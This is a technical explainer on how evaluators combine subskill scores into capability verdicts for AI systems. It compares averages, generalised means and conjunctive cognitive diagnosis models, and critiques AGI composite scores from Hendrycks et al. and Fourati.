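# Compensatory and conjunctive aggregation of subskills in measuring AI capabilities

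## Subskills, scores and the three places where they are combined

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), government institutes and academic researchers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. Many of the abilities they want to measure are too large or too expensive to test in one piece, so they often test the component abilities, called subskills. Breaking into a company's computer network, for instance, draws on finding a weak point, writing code that exploits it and moving from one machine to the next. To get from subskill scores to a verdict on the larger task, an evaluator needs an aggregation rule, which is a formula or decision procedure that turns several subskill results into one score or verdict.

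Most disagreement about such rules is about whether strength in one subskill may make up for weakness in another. The answer can change which of two systems ranks higher. For dangerous abilities, it can also change whether a developer concludes that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level at which the developer has said stronger safeguards apply.

### Compensatory, conjunctive and disjunctive rules

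A course average is a compensatory rule. A student who earns 90 on the exam and 50 on the essay finishes with 70, the same as a student who earns 70 on both, because the strong exam offsets the weak essay. Evaluators of AI systems do the same when they combine several component scores into a single composite score, usually a weighted average.

A driving test with compulsory parts uses a conjunctive rule, which requires success on every part. A candidate who drives through a red light fails even with full marks on the written theory paper. Noncompensatory rules limit or forbid offsetting a weak result with a strong one, and the conjunctive rule is the strictest of them.

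Under a disjunctive rule, success in any one of several subskills, routes or attempts is enough. For example, a traveller can still reach an island by plane if the ferry is cancelled. Similarly, a student who may resit an exam needs to pass only once.

A simple family of rules lies between the last two. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) studies people who screen a large set of options, such as employers with a pile of job applications. The screener has *m* criteria and accepts an option that meets at least *t* of them. Setting *t* to *m* gives the conjunctive rule, and setting *t* to 1 gives the disjunctive rule. An employer who requires every criterion and finds too few acceptable applicants can either lower the standard on some criterion or lower *t*.

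Kohli and Jedidi also write the rule as a sum. Let *x* be 1 for each criterion that an option meets and 0 for each that it misses; the screener accepts the option if the *x* values add up to at least *t*. When *t* equals *m*, the number of criteria, only a perfect total passes, so meeting one criterion cannot offset missing another. A plus sign in the formula is therefore weak evidence that a rule is compensatory. Whether it is depends on what is added and on the pass mark.

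### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from the psychology of measurement and choice. Kohli and Jedidi trace the conjunctive and disjunctive rules to H. M. Johnson in 1935, apparently to his short article *Some Neglected Principles in Aptitude-Testing*. They rely on Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist who wrote about the rules in 1951. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) describes his main contribution as analysing the qualitative structures behind data on similarity and preference. The question of how people weigh several attributes at once was part of that research. In 1970 Einhorn reported that conjunctive and disjunctive models, approximated with nonlinear functions, fitted certain decision data better than the usual linear model.

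In personnel selection, the practical dispute was whether to combine an applicant's test scores by regression into a single predicted level of job performance, which lets a high score offset a low one, or to set a separate cutoff for each test. The US Employment Service used cutoffs with its General Aptitude Test Battery. The National Academies' *Validity Generalization Applied to the GATB* describes how the service built a short battery for each specific job from two to four aptitudes with cutoff scores. A current teaching page, Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, describes much the same choice and credits Ock and Oswald (2018) with formalising the trade-off. A compensatory system often keeps more information and leads to better expected job performance, while a sequence of hurdles saves money because the employer gives the expensive tests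 only to applicants who passed the cheaper ones.

### Two models with different profiles

Suppose an evaluator tests two AI models on the same four subskills and records the share of items each model solves. Model A scores 0.95 on three subskills and 0.30 on the fourth. Model B scores 0.75 on all four. Which model is more capable?

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four scores | 0.79 | 0.75 | A |
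| Weakest score (minimum) | 0.30 | 0.75 | B |
| Chance of succeeding at all four (product) | 0.26 | 0.32 | B |
| Chance of succeeding at three or more | 0.90 | 0.74 | A |
| Chance of succeeding at one or more | over 0.999 | 0.996 | A |

The last three rows assume that each score is the probability that the model succeeds when a task calls for that subskill, and that success at one subskill is independent of success at another. Both assumptions are convenient, but real tasks may violate either.

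The ranking by product is easier to reverse than the ranking by average. On the average, Model A would keep its lead until its fourth score fell from 0.30 to 0.15. On the product, it would catch Model B if that score rose to about 0.37. Improving its other three subskills would not be enough. Even if Model A became perfect at all three, its product would rise only from 0.26 to 0.30, because a product of probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them. Still, the product lets stronger subskills offset the weakest a little, which the minimum does not.

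The result also depends on the cut-off and on how many subskills must meet it. An evaluator who requires at least 0.70 on every subskill passes Model B and fails Model A. If the cut-off rises to 0.80, both models fail under the conjunctive rule, Model B on all four subskills and Model A on one. An evaluator who required 0.80 on any three subskills would pass only Model A.

### Inside one task, across tasks and in a decision

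An evaluator needs an aggregation rule in three places, and arguments about the right rule often go wrong because the parties have different places in mind. Within a task, the rule describes how subskills combine to produce success or failure on a single attempt. Across tasks, it combines many results into a composite score. In a decision, it turns several results into a verdict, such as whether to release a model or strengthen its safeguards.

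Subskills can be combined within a single task, as in a model of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs had to find and reach a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) modelled 68 entrants on 69 of the competition's tasks. For navigation, they took an entrant's estimated ability, subtracted the difficulty due to the reward's distance and position, adjusted for any preference for turning left or right, and passed the result through an S-shaped curve to get a value between 0 and 1. They treated vision similarly, with smaller rewards counting as harder to see. They multiplied the two values because neither ability is useful without the other, and then allowed for noise. For other tasks, they allow an additive link, where abilities can substitute for each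 other, or a generalised mean, a type of average that can be made more or less strict.

They tested the model by holding back a fifth of the tasks and predicting success on them, and they repeated this 15 times. For entrants that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the model's predictions were more accurate than those based on the entrant's overall success rate. This supports taking each task's demands into account. It gives much weaker support for multiplying navigation and vision, because the model was compared with a plain success rate and not with a model that adds the two.

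An entrant's overall success rate combines results across tasks additively. Each solved task counts the same, so a success on one makes up for a failure on another. One entrant, Juohmaru, solved 54% of the tasks, with estimated abilities near the middle of the scale for both navigation and vision. The same competition is therefore conjunctive within each task and additive across tasks, without contradiction.

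Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 25 for each subskill, and each task needs only its own subskill. Model A should solve about 79 and Model B 75. If each of the 100 tasks instead needs all four subskills, Model A should solve about 26 and Model B about 32. The ranking reverses even though the evaluator reports a simple average in both cases. Saying that a benchmark "just averages" therefore specifies how results are combined across tasks, but not how subskills combine within a task.

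*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a worked example that combines results in all three places. A hypothetical law firm wants to use an AI product to draft research memos, which its lawyers then review. The standard within each memo is conjunctive. A memo is free of defects only if every citation leads to a source, every cited passage supports its point, and the memo omits no authority that controls the question. Across memos, the firm counts the defective ones and estimates the share that remain defective after review. The final decision is also conjunctive. The firm will approve a type of request only if a cautious upper estimate of that share is below 3% and no memo still contains a citation that leads nowhere.

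Reynolds gives made-up results for 200 requests of each of two types. On questions about termination clauses, one memo remained defective, which put the upper estimate of the defect rate at 2.35%, and no dead citations survived. On questions about reasonable notice, 18 memos remained defective and two dead citations survived. The firm can approve use for termination clauses but must refuse it for reasonable notice, however good the termination-clause results are.

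Even when a job is fully conjunctive, meaning that it requires every subskill, the best decision on noisy scores lets a high score offset a slightly low one, because a score is only evidence about an ability. Lord argued in *Multiple Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement* (1961) that the theoretical case for multiple cut-offs does not apply when the tests contain error. He published the case of two selection variables as *Cutting scores and errors of measurement* (1962). As an invented example, suppose a job requires two abilities, and the chance that an applicant has enough of one is independent of the chance that they have enough of the other. One applicant scores exactly at the cut-off on both tests. If each score leaves a 50% chance that the true ability is sufficient, the chance that both are sufficient is 25%. Another applicant scores slightly below one cut-off, which leaves a 40%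 chance, and far above the other, which leaves a 99% chance, so the chance that both are sufficient is about 40%. Multiple cut-offs would admit the first applicant and reject the second, although the second is more likely to have both abilities.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems, whose subskill scores come from a finite number of test items. It is weaker when a score is far from the requirement. Model A scores 0.30 on its fourth subskill against a requirement of 0.70, so a test of reasonable length would leave little doubt that it falls short.

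### When a rule is a finding and when it is a definition

Measurement theorists distinguish between reflective and formative constructs. In a reflective construct, the capability exists apart from the tests and causes their results, as a fever causes the readings on several thermometers. An aggregation rule is then an empirical claim about how tasks get solved, and it can be false. For example, if evaluators claim that a task needs both navigation and vision, but blind agents keep solving it, their rule is wrong. In a formative construct, the components make up the capability, as ten events make up a decathlon score. The aggregation rule is then part of the capability's definition, and evaluators have to justify it by its purpose. No experiment could refute the decathlon's points table, so one can only argue that it serves its purpose badly, for instance by rewarding specialists when the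 aim is to find the best all-round athlete.

Educational testing treats the rule for combining subskills within a task in the reflective way. In *Modeling conditional probabilities in complex educational assessments* (2002), Mislevy, Almond and colleagues start with experts' judgements about whether a task is conjunctive, compensatory, disjunctive or some combination, then use students' responses to update the model's parameters. Composite scores for AI systems are often closer to the decathlon. For Reynolds, a weighted sum that lets one domain offset another may be acceptable in a descriptive index, but not where the intended use contains a bottleneck (a step or subskill whose weakness limits the whole task) or a red line (an outcome that no other success may offset). Evidence that a score works as a description does not show that it works as a measure of a capability, a predictor or an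 input to a decision.

A decision rule depends on both facts and values. Whether a dead citation can reach a client after review is a factual question, but whether the firm should ever accept one in exchange for faster work is, as Reynolds says of his red line, a choice about which errors may be traded against which gains. A phrase like "cyber capability" can hide this difference. If an evaluator means an underlying ability to carry out attacks, the accuracy of Model A's 0.79 depends on how attacks actually succeed. If the evaluator means the average of four test scores, 0.79 is correct by definition, but whether to base a safety decision on it remains an open question.

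## Additive composites and stricter averages

To compute a weighted average, an evaluator multiplies each subskill's score by a chosen weight and adds the products. The weights usually sum to 1, which keeps the result on the same scale as the scores. Equal weights give the averages from the earlier comparison, 0.79 for Model A (0.95 on three subskills and 0.30 on the fourth) and 0.75 for Model B (0.75 on all four).

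In an additive composite, the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the subskills. If navigation has a weight of 0.4 and vision a weight of 0.2, a one-point gain on navigation makes up for a two-point loss on vision. The rate is the same everywhere on the scale, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 on a subskill lowers the composite by as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

Changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking. Model B overtakes Model A once the fourth subskill carries more than about 31% of the total weight, with the rest shared equally among the other three. At 40%, Model A's composite score is only 0.69. Even so, a zero on one subskill can lower a model's composite score by at most that subskill's weight.

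*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which sets out a framework for interpreting AI performance, gives half the weight in its generality score to a single sensory and motor domain. The four cognitive domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) get an eighth each, so a system must gain four points on one of them to make up for one point lost on sensing and movement. A system with top marks in all four kinds of reasoning but no ability to sense or move scores 0.5, as does one that senses and moves perfectly but cannot reason.

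### What a point is worth

An exchange rate between two scales means little unless a point on one is comparable to a point on the other. Reynolds calls this requirement commensurability and distinguishes it from compensability, which is whether offsetting is acceptable for the use at hand. Components can have either property without the other. The defect counts for his law firm's two types of request are commensurable, but the firm will not let one offset the other. A laptop buyer may trade battery life for lower weight, although hours and grams have no common unit until the buyer decides how many grams an hour is worth.

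Rescaling every component to a 0–1 range does not solve the problem, because the difficulty of the test items still determines what a point is worth. Suppose an evaluator doubles the length of the fourth test by adding easy items that both models solve. Model A's score on that test rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and Model B's from 0.75 to 0.875. Neither model has changed, but Model A's lead on the overall average grows from 0.04 to 0.09. The easy items halve the gap between the models on the fourth test, which has the same effect on the comparison as halving that test's weight.

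The LAPITHS score has a further difficulty, because the grades its graders give each domain (0, 0.5 or 1) are ordinal, meaning that they rank performances without fixing how far apart they are. One system might earn the middle grade in all five domains, for a total of 0.5, while another earns full marks in three reasoning domains and nothing elsewhere, for a total of 0.375. If the middle grade were 0.3 instead, the grades would still be in the same order, but the first system's total would drop to 0.3, below the second's.

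Tests with equal weights can also affect a composite unequally if their scores differ in spread. Suppose 20 models take two uncorrelated tests with equal weights, and the standard deviation of their scores is 0.02 on the first test and 0.20 on the second. Each test contributes to the composite's variance in proportion to its squared weight times its squared standard deviation. The second test therefore contributes 100 times as much as the first, and the composite ranks the models almost exactly as the second test alone would. If the tests are correlated, their covariance also contributes and can raise or lower a test's share.

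A common remedy is to divide each score by the standard deviation of its test. In this example, a point on the first test would then be worth ten points on the second. Whether a difference of 0.02 should count that much depends on whether it reflects a real difference in ability or mostly noise. The relative weights of the tests would also depend on which models are compared, so adding a few very weak ones could change the weights for every model.

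Reynolds, following the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa, describes weights as preferences that depend on the range of each component. A buyer choosing among laptops priced from $900 to $950 can give price little weight, but should give it far more if prices run from $500 to $3,000. Similarly, "reasoning matters twice as much as memory" does not determine any weights until the speaker says how large a change in each they mean.

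### The generalised mean

An evaluator who finds a constant exchange rate too generous can use a generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores with equal weights, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p* to return to the original scale. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. Model A's reciprocals are 1.05 three times and 3.33 once, which average 1.62, so its harmonic mean is 0.62.

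The formula is undefined at *p* = 0 because it contains 1/*p*. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

| Exponent | Type of average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Arithmetic | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| p = 0 | Geometric | 0.71 | 0.75 |
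| p = −1 | Harmonic | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| p towards minus infinity | Weakest score | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Model B's scores are all 0.75, so their average is 0.75 for any exponent. The two models tie near *p* = 0.46, with Model A ahead at 0.5 and Model B ahead at 0.4. An evaluator cannot determine which exponent to use from the scores alone.

Lowering *p* makes the exchange rate depend on how weak a subskill is. With equal weights, a small gain on subskill *i* offsets a loss on subskill *j* that is (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−p) times as large. Model A's strong scores are about 3.2 times its weak one. A point on the weak subskill is worth one point on a strong one at *p* = 1, about 3.2 points at *p* = 0, and about 10 at *p* = −1. Gains on strong subskills can still offset losses on the weak one at all three exponents, but the gains needed grow as *p* falls.

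The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as the product of their scores, because it is a root of that product. However, it is not a probability of success: Model A's geometric mean was 0.71, but its probability of succeeding on all four subskills was the product, 0.26.

A stricter exponent does not make up for a poorly matched scale either. After the evaluator adds the easy items to the fourth test, Model A's geometric mean rises to 0.86 and Model B's to 0.78. Model A now leads on the geometric mean, which had favoured Model B, and Model B remains ahead only when the models are compared by their weakest scores.

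### Ten domains and one AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an additive composite to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Its ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

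| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 58 |

Hendrycks and colleagues also give GPT-5's total as 57%. The difference matches an inconsistency in working memory, which gets 5 points in their summary and 4 in their detailed breakdown.

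The scores within each domain are also additive. In auditory processing, speech recognition is worth four points and voice quality three, while phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement are worth one each. GPT-5 scored six points on speech recognition and voice quality combined and zero on the other three.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible aggregation rule could rank GPT-4 higher. The choice of rule affects only the size of GPT-5's measured gain and its distance from 100%.

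Hendrycks and colleagues worry that strengths can hide weaknesses. They argue that current systems rely on "capability contortions", such as feeding a model a very long text each time because it cannot store what it learned before, or attaching a search tool to a model that recalls facts unreliably. They say that these workarounds mask the underlying limits and can create a brittle illusion of general ability. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its total power.

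In that argument, compensation happens while a system works, when one ability does the job of another. The paper tries to exclude this by testing abilities separately, but its AGI score adds up the points afterwards, so a point gained on one ability makes up for a point lost on another. The paper acknowledges that a system could score 90% overall with zero on long-term memory storage and still be impaired by a form of "amnesia". It therefore recommends reporting the full profile alongside the score.

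They also describe equal weighting as one of many reasonable schemes. Reynolds (2025) replies in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. He proposes basing the weights on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in human test data and on a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

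These weights raise GPT-5's total from 58% to about 65% when applied to the published domain scores. This is partly because long-term memory storage receives only 7%, even though Reynolds gives its absence as his main reason for rejecting equal weights. A system with no storage that was perfect at everything else would score 93%, compared with 90% under equal weights. Reynolds calls the numbers a starting point and recommends reporting them next to the equal-weight score. Still, a missing ability lowers a weighted average only slightly unless that ability's weight is very large.

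### Fourati's stricter average and its floor

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead of the weights. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that a system can look general under the ordinary average while failing completely in one of them. He supports this with the engineering principle that a system's weakest component limits the whole, and evidence that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others.

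The engineering principle is relevant where abilities work together on a task. The correlations are weaker support because they show only that abilities tend to occur together in people. Better schooling could raise two abilities at once even if no task needed both.

Fourati applies the generalised mean to the ten domain scores. GPT-5 scores 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and zero, after rounding, at *p* = −1. GPT-4 scores 27%, 16% and zero at the first three of these exponents. Because he regards the ordinary average as too lenient and the weakest score as too insensitive to progress, he averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. This area-under-the-curve score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

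GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on the floor that Fourati substitutes for scores of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so he replaces any zero with one in a million (0.0001%). He says this is small enough to leave the other scores unaffected and can stand for a minimum detectable ability. The table below recomputes GPT-5's results with higher floors, using the same domain scores.

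| Floor in place of zero | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 16% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 1% | 29% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 36% |

The ordinary average barely changes, since raising one of ten scores from zero to 1% adds only a tenth of a point, but the geometric mean more than doubles. With one zero among ten domains, every tenfold increase in the floor multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.26, so the 16% depends on the floor at least as much as on GPT-5's measured abilities.

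The published scores are also too coarse to justify a floor of one in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten in each domain, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. A system that scores zero could have an ability of one in a million or of 1%. If the floor stands for the smallest ability the tests can detect, 1% is already a generous estimate of their precision.

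The floor also affects how large an improvement looks. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. He takes this as evidence that fixing one critical deficit can greatly improve the whole system. But 23 of those 39 points would come from raising the storage score from one in a million to 1%, a change the tests could not detect. His qualitative point still holds with a floor of 1%, because the geometric mean would rise from 39% to 55%, a much larger gain than in the ordinary average.

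The same applies to the system with "amnesia". If it were perfect in the other nine domains, its geometric mean would be 25% with Fourati's floor and 63% with a floor of 1%, and readers could not tell from either number what the system could do. An evaluator who considered long-term storage indispensable would find 63% far too high, while one who saw it as one useful ability among ten might find 25% far too low.

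Fourati calls 24% an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence because the domain scores are ordinary averages of narrower tests. When he recomputes on-the-spot reasoning as a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19%. The drop again comes from a single zero, on a test of adapting to unstated rules that carries a tenth of the domain's weight. Raising the floor to 1% increases the 19% to about 48%. The upper bound therefore also depends on the floor, and his own area score for GPT-5 exceeds 24% once the floor is 0.1% or higher.

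The area score reduces some of this sensitivity because it averages over lenient exponents as well as strict ones, but the range of exponents is also a choice. If Fourati used no floor, every exponent at or below zero would give a score of zero to any system that scored zero in one domain. The area score could then not exceed 50%, even if the system were perfect in every other domain.

### Do outside benchmarks support the stricter score?

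Fourati compares the area score and the ordinary average with results on tests not used in the ten domain scores. GPT-5 has an area score of 24% and an ordinary average of 58%. The area score is closer to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where one version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another about 10%. GPT-4 has an area score of 7% and an ordinary average of 27%, and the area score is again closer to its result of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Fourati concludes that the area score captures how well a system performs across different abilities.

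This evidence is weak because it rests on two models, each compared with a different benchmark. Benchmarks also vary so much in difficulty that almost any composite will be close to one of them. In Fourati's table of later results, GPT-5.1 scores 1% on one set of mathematics problems and 94% on another. Its average across all 17 benchmarks is 58%, the same as GPT-5's ordinary AGI score. If closeness to an outside result were enough to support a composite, this match would support the ordinary average just as well.

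Later ARC-AGI-2 results weaken the match further. The same table, which uses results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, lists the model at 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the GPT-5 results. Fourati's area score for Gemini 3 Pro across the 17 benchmarks is 67%, more than twice its ARC-AGI-2 score, even though ARC-AGI-2 is one of the 17. This is not a direct test of the AGI version, which uses the ten cognitive domains instead of the 17 benchmarks, but it does show that the area score is not reliably close to the ARC-AGI-2 score.

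An AI system can solve a puzzle from the information in front of it without remembering anything from a previous session, so a developer could raise a model's ARC-AGI-2 score substantially while its score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero and held its area score down. A better check would be to fix the exponent and floor in advance, score many systems on all ten domains, and see which average best predicts results on tasks chosen because they draw on several domains at once.

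Fourati's 17 benchmarks provide a real case in which the choice of average reverses a ranking. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher geometric mean (about 42% to 40%). Most of the reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests understanding of what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scores 3.5% on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on both averages.

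Whether the reversal is informative depends on the use. A score of 3.5% on screen understanding matters for operating a computer but not for help with written mathematics, and someone who wants a system to operate a computer would learn more from that score than from either average. The geometric mean also magnifies differences that may be noise. The two models score 1.0% and 1.6% on the hardest mathematics benchmark, and this 0.6-point gap affects the geometric mean more than the 14.5-point gap between them on a test of long documents.

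### When an additive index is defensible

An ordinary average has a clear meaning when each task needs only one subskill and the weights match how often each kind of task arises. If 40% of a help desk's requests need translation and 60% need arithmetic, and an AI system handles 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second, it will handle 78% of all requests. Both scores are shares of requests handled, so they have a common unit and successes on one kind add to successes on the other. The average would mislead if many requests needed both subskills.

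An additive index is also a reasonable description of breadth. The AGI score shows that GPT-5 covers about twice as much of a fixed list of abilities as GPT-4, if readers accept the list and the weights. It does not show that GPT-5 is 58% of the way to doing what an educated adult does. Reynolds adds that an index can predict a particular outcome without measuring any single underlying ability.

An additive index is better for tracking trends than the strictest rules. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains. The ordinary average reflected all seven gains, while the weakest score stayed at zero. Fourati gives the same reason for not using the weakest score to measure progress. The tests and weights have to stay the same, or a change in the index may reflect a change in its design.

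An index can stay steady while the scores that make it up change a lot. Reynolds describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by almost seven points on average, some up and some down.

The choice of weights matters least when the components rise and fall together, because different weighted averages then rank systems in much the same way. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. He also reports Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which one common dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023–2024 but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are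 too few to establish a general shift. If the pattern holds more widely, rankings will depend more on the weights than they used to, and evaluators should report results under several sets of weights.

An additive index is a poor guide when a system lacks a component that the intended use depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues say that feeding a model ever longer texts does not scale to work that builds up context over days or weeks. A company choosing a system for such a project should therefore look first at the score for long-term memory storage, a domain where total failure lowers the AGI score by only ten points.

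## Models in which a task requires every subskill

The averages discussed so far start from subskill scores, but often an evaluator has only right and wrong answers to questions that each draw on several subskills. A cognitive diagnosis model is a statistical model that uses the pattern of those answers to infer which subskills a test-taker has. Psychologists and statisticians developed such models for education, where knowing that a pupil cannot borrow in subtraction helps a teacher more than knowing that the pupil scored 62%. Many of the best-known models use the conjunctive rule.

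### Which question needs which subskill

In the simplest cognitive diagnosis models, a test-taker either has a subskill or lacks it. Three subskills therefore give eight possible profiles, from none to all three, and *K* subskills give 2^*K*. The evaluator also needs a Q-matrix, a table of which subskills each test item requires.

Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, build one for a test of children's reasoning. In the test, 417 pupils in second to fourth grade saw, for example, that stick A was shorter than stick B and that B was shorter than C. They then had to work out how A compared with C without seeing that pair. The nine tasks used sticks that differed in length, disks that differed in size or clay balls that differed in weight, with three, four or five objects each. Junker and Sijtsma list six subskills: reasoning about length, size or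 weight, and keeping the first two comparisons, a third and a fourth in mind. Four of the nine rows look like this:

| Task | Length | Size | Weight | First two comparisons | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sticks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five sticks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four disks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four balls | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model with one ability per child and one difficulty per task fitted these answers well. Junker and Sijtsma still wanted a different model, because a teacher cannot tell from a child's position on a single scale whether the child has trouble with weights or with keeping a third comparison in mind.

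### The DINA model

The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") has two steps. The first works out whether the test-taker has everything the item needs. Let α be 1 for each subskill that the test-taker has and 0 for each that they lack, and let *q* be the item's entry for that subskill in the Q-matrix. Then

ξ = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

A subskill that the item does not need has *q* = 0. Anything to the power 0 counts as 1 here, so that subskill does not affect the product. The remaining factors are the α values of the required subskills, so ξ is 0 if any of them is 0 and 1 otherwise.

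The second step adds noise. The slip *s* is the probability that someone with every required subskill answers wrongly, and the guess *g* is the probability that someone who lacks at least one answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer is

P = (1 − s)^ξ × g^(1 − ξ)

which equals 1 − *s* when ξ is 1 and *g* when ξ is 0.

Suppose an item needs three subskills and has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. A test-taker with all three subskills succeeds with probability 0.90, but one with only two succeeds with probability 0.20, the same as one with none. An additive model with equal steps and the same two extremes would add about 0.23 for each subskill, so a test-taker with two would succeed with probability 0.67.

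To diagnose a test-taker, the evaluator uses the model to infer subskills from answers. Suppose a test-taker certainly has two of the three subskills and has a 50% chance of having the third. A correct answer is 4.5 times as likely if they have the third subskill (0.90 against 0.20), so it raises the probability that they have it to 82%. A wrong answer is eight times as likely if they lack it (0.80 against 0.10), so it lowers the probability to 11%. If they lack one of the other two subskills, however, the answer gives no information about the third, because their chance of success is 0.20 either way. Junker and Sijtsma state this as a general property of DINA. A test made up of questions that each need many subskills will therefore reveal little about weak test-takers, because they will fail nearly all the questions and the test cannot show which subskills they lack.

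When Junker and Sijtsma fitted DINA to the children's answers, most of the slip and guess estimates stayed close to their starting values and had wide margins of error. For the task with three disks, the estimates implied that children with all the required subskills succeeded 51% of the time, while children who lacked at least one succeeded 66% of the time. They concluded that the six subskills did not predict success very well. The test had only nine tasks for six subskills, and it suited a single scale.

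The names "slip" and "guess" can also be misleading. Junker and Sijtsma suggest that real slips and lucky guesses may be the least important reasons for a mismatch between ξ and the answer. A badly worded question, a mistake in the Q-matrix or a different way of solving the problem can also cause one. In the disk tasks, many children could see which disk was larger and did not need to reason from the comparisons. The scoring gave credit only for a correct deduction, so nobody passed the tasks with four and five disks. If it had given credit for any correct answer, the answers children found by looking would have counted as guesses.

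### What a missing subskill costs

DINA gives a test-taker who lacks one subskill the same probability of success as a test-taker who lacks all of them. Other models relax this rule or reverse it. The table shows the probability of success under each model on the same three-subskill item. Each model is set to give 0.20 to a test-taker with no subskills and 0.90 to a test-taker with all three.

| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
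|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| NIDA or reduced RUM, equal penalties | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Additive, equal steps | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| DINO | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

NIDA (short for "noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate") puts the noise in each subskill instead of in the whole item. Someone who has a subskill applies it successfully with probability 1 − *s*, and someone who lacks it still gets that part right with probability *g*. A correct answer requires getting every part right, so its probability is the product of these probabilities over the required subskills. In the example, the probability of success on each subskill is 0.965 for those who have it and 0.585 for those who lack it.

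Under NIDA, each subskill has the same slip and guess probabilities in every item that uses it. When these probabilities differ a lot between subskills, a test-taker with more of the required subskills can have a lower chance of success. For example, the task with four sticks requires reasoning about length, remembering the first two comparisons and remembering a third. With Junker and Sijtsma's rough estimates, a child who has the length and third-comparison subskills but cannot remember the first two comparisons succeeds about 5% of the time, while a child who has only the subskill of remembering the first two succeeds about 7% of the time.

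The reduced reparameterized unified model, or reduced RUM, lets the cost of a missing subskill vary from item to item. It starts from π, the probability of success for someone with every required subskill, and multiplies it by a penalty *r* between 0 and 1 for each one that is missing:

P = π × r₁^(1 − α₁) × r₂^(1 − α₂) × r₃^(1 − α₃)

Equal penalties of about 0.61 produce the row in the table. Unequal penalties can make one subskill the bottleneck within a single item. If π is 0.90 and the penalties are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, someone who lacks only the first subskill succeeds 9% of the time, while someone who lacks only the second succeeds 81% of the time. Psychometricians class the model as conjunctive because only those with every subskill have the best chance of success. But taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which having one subskill can partly make up for lacking another,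 so "conjunctive" means much less for this model than for DINA.

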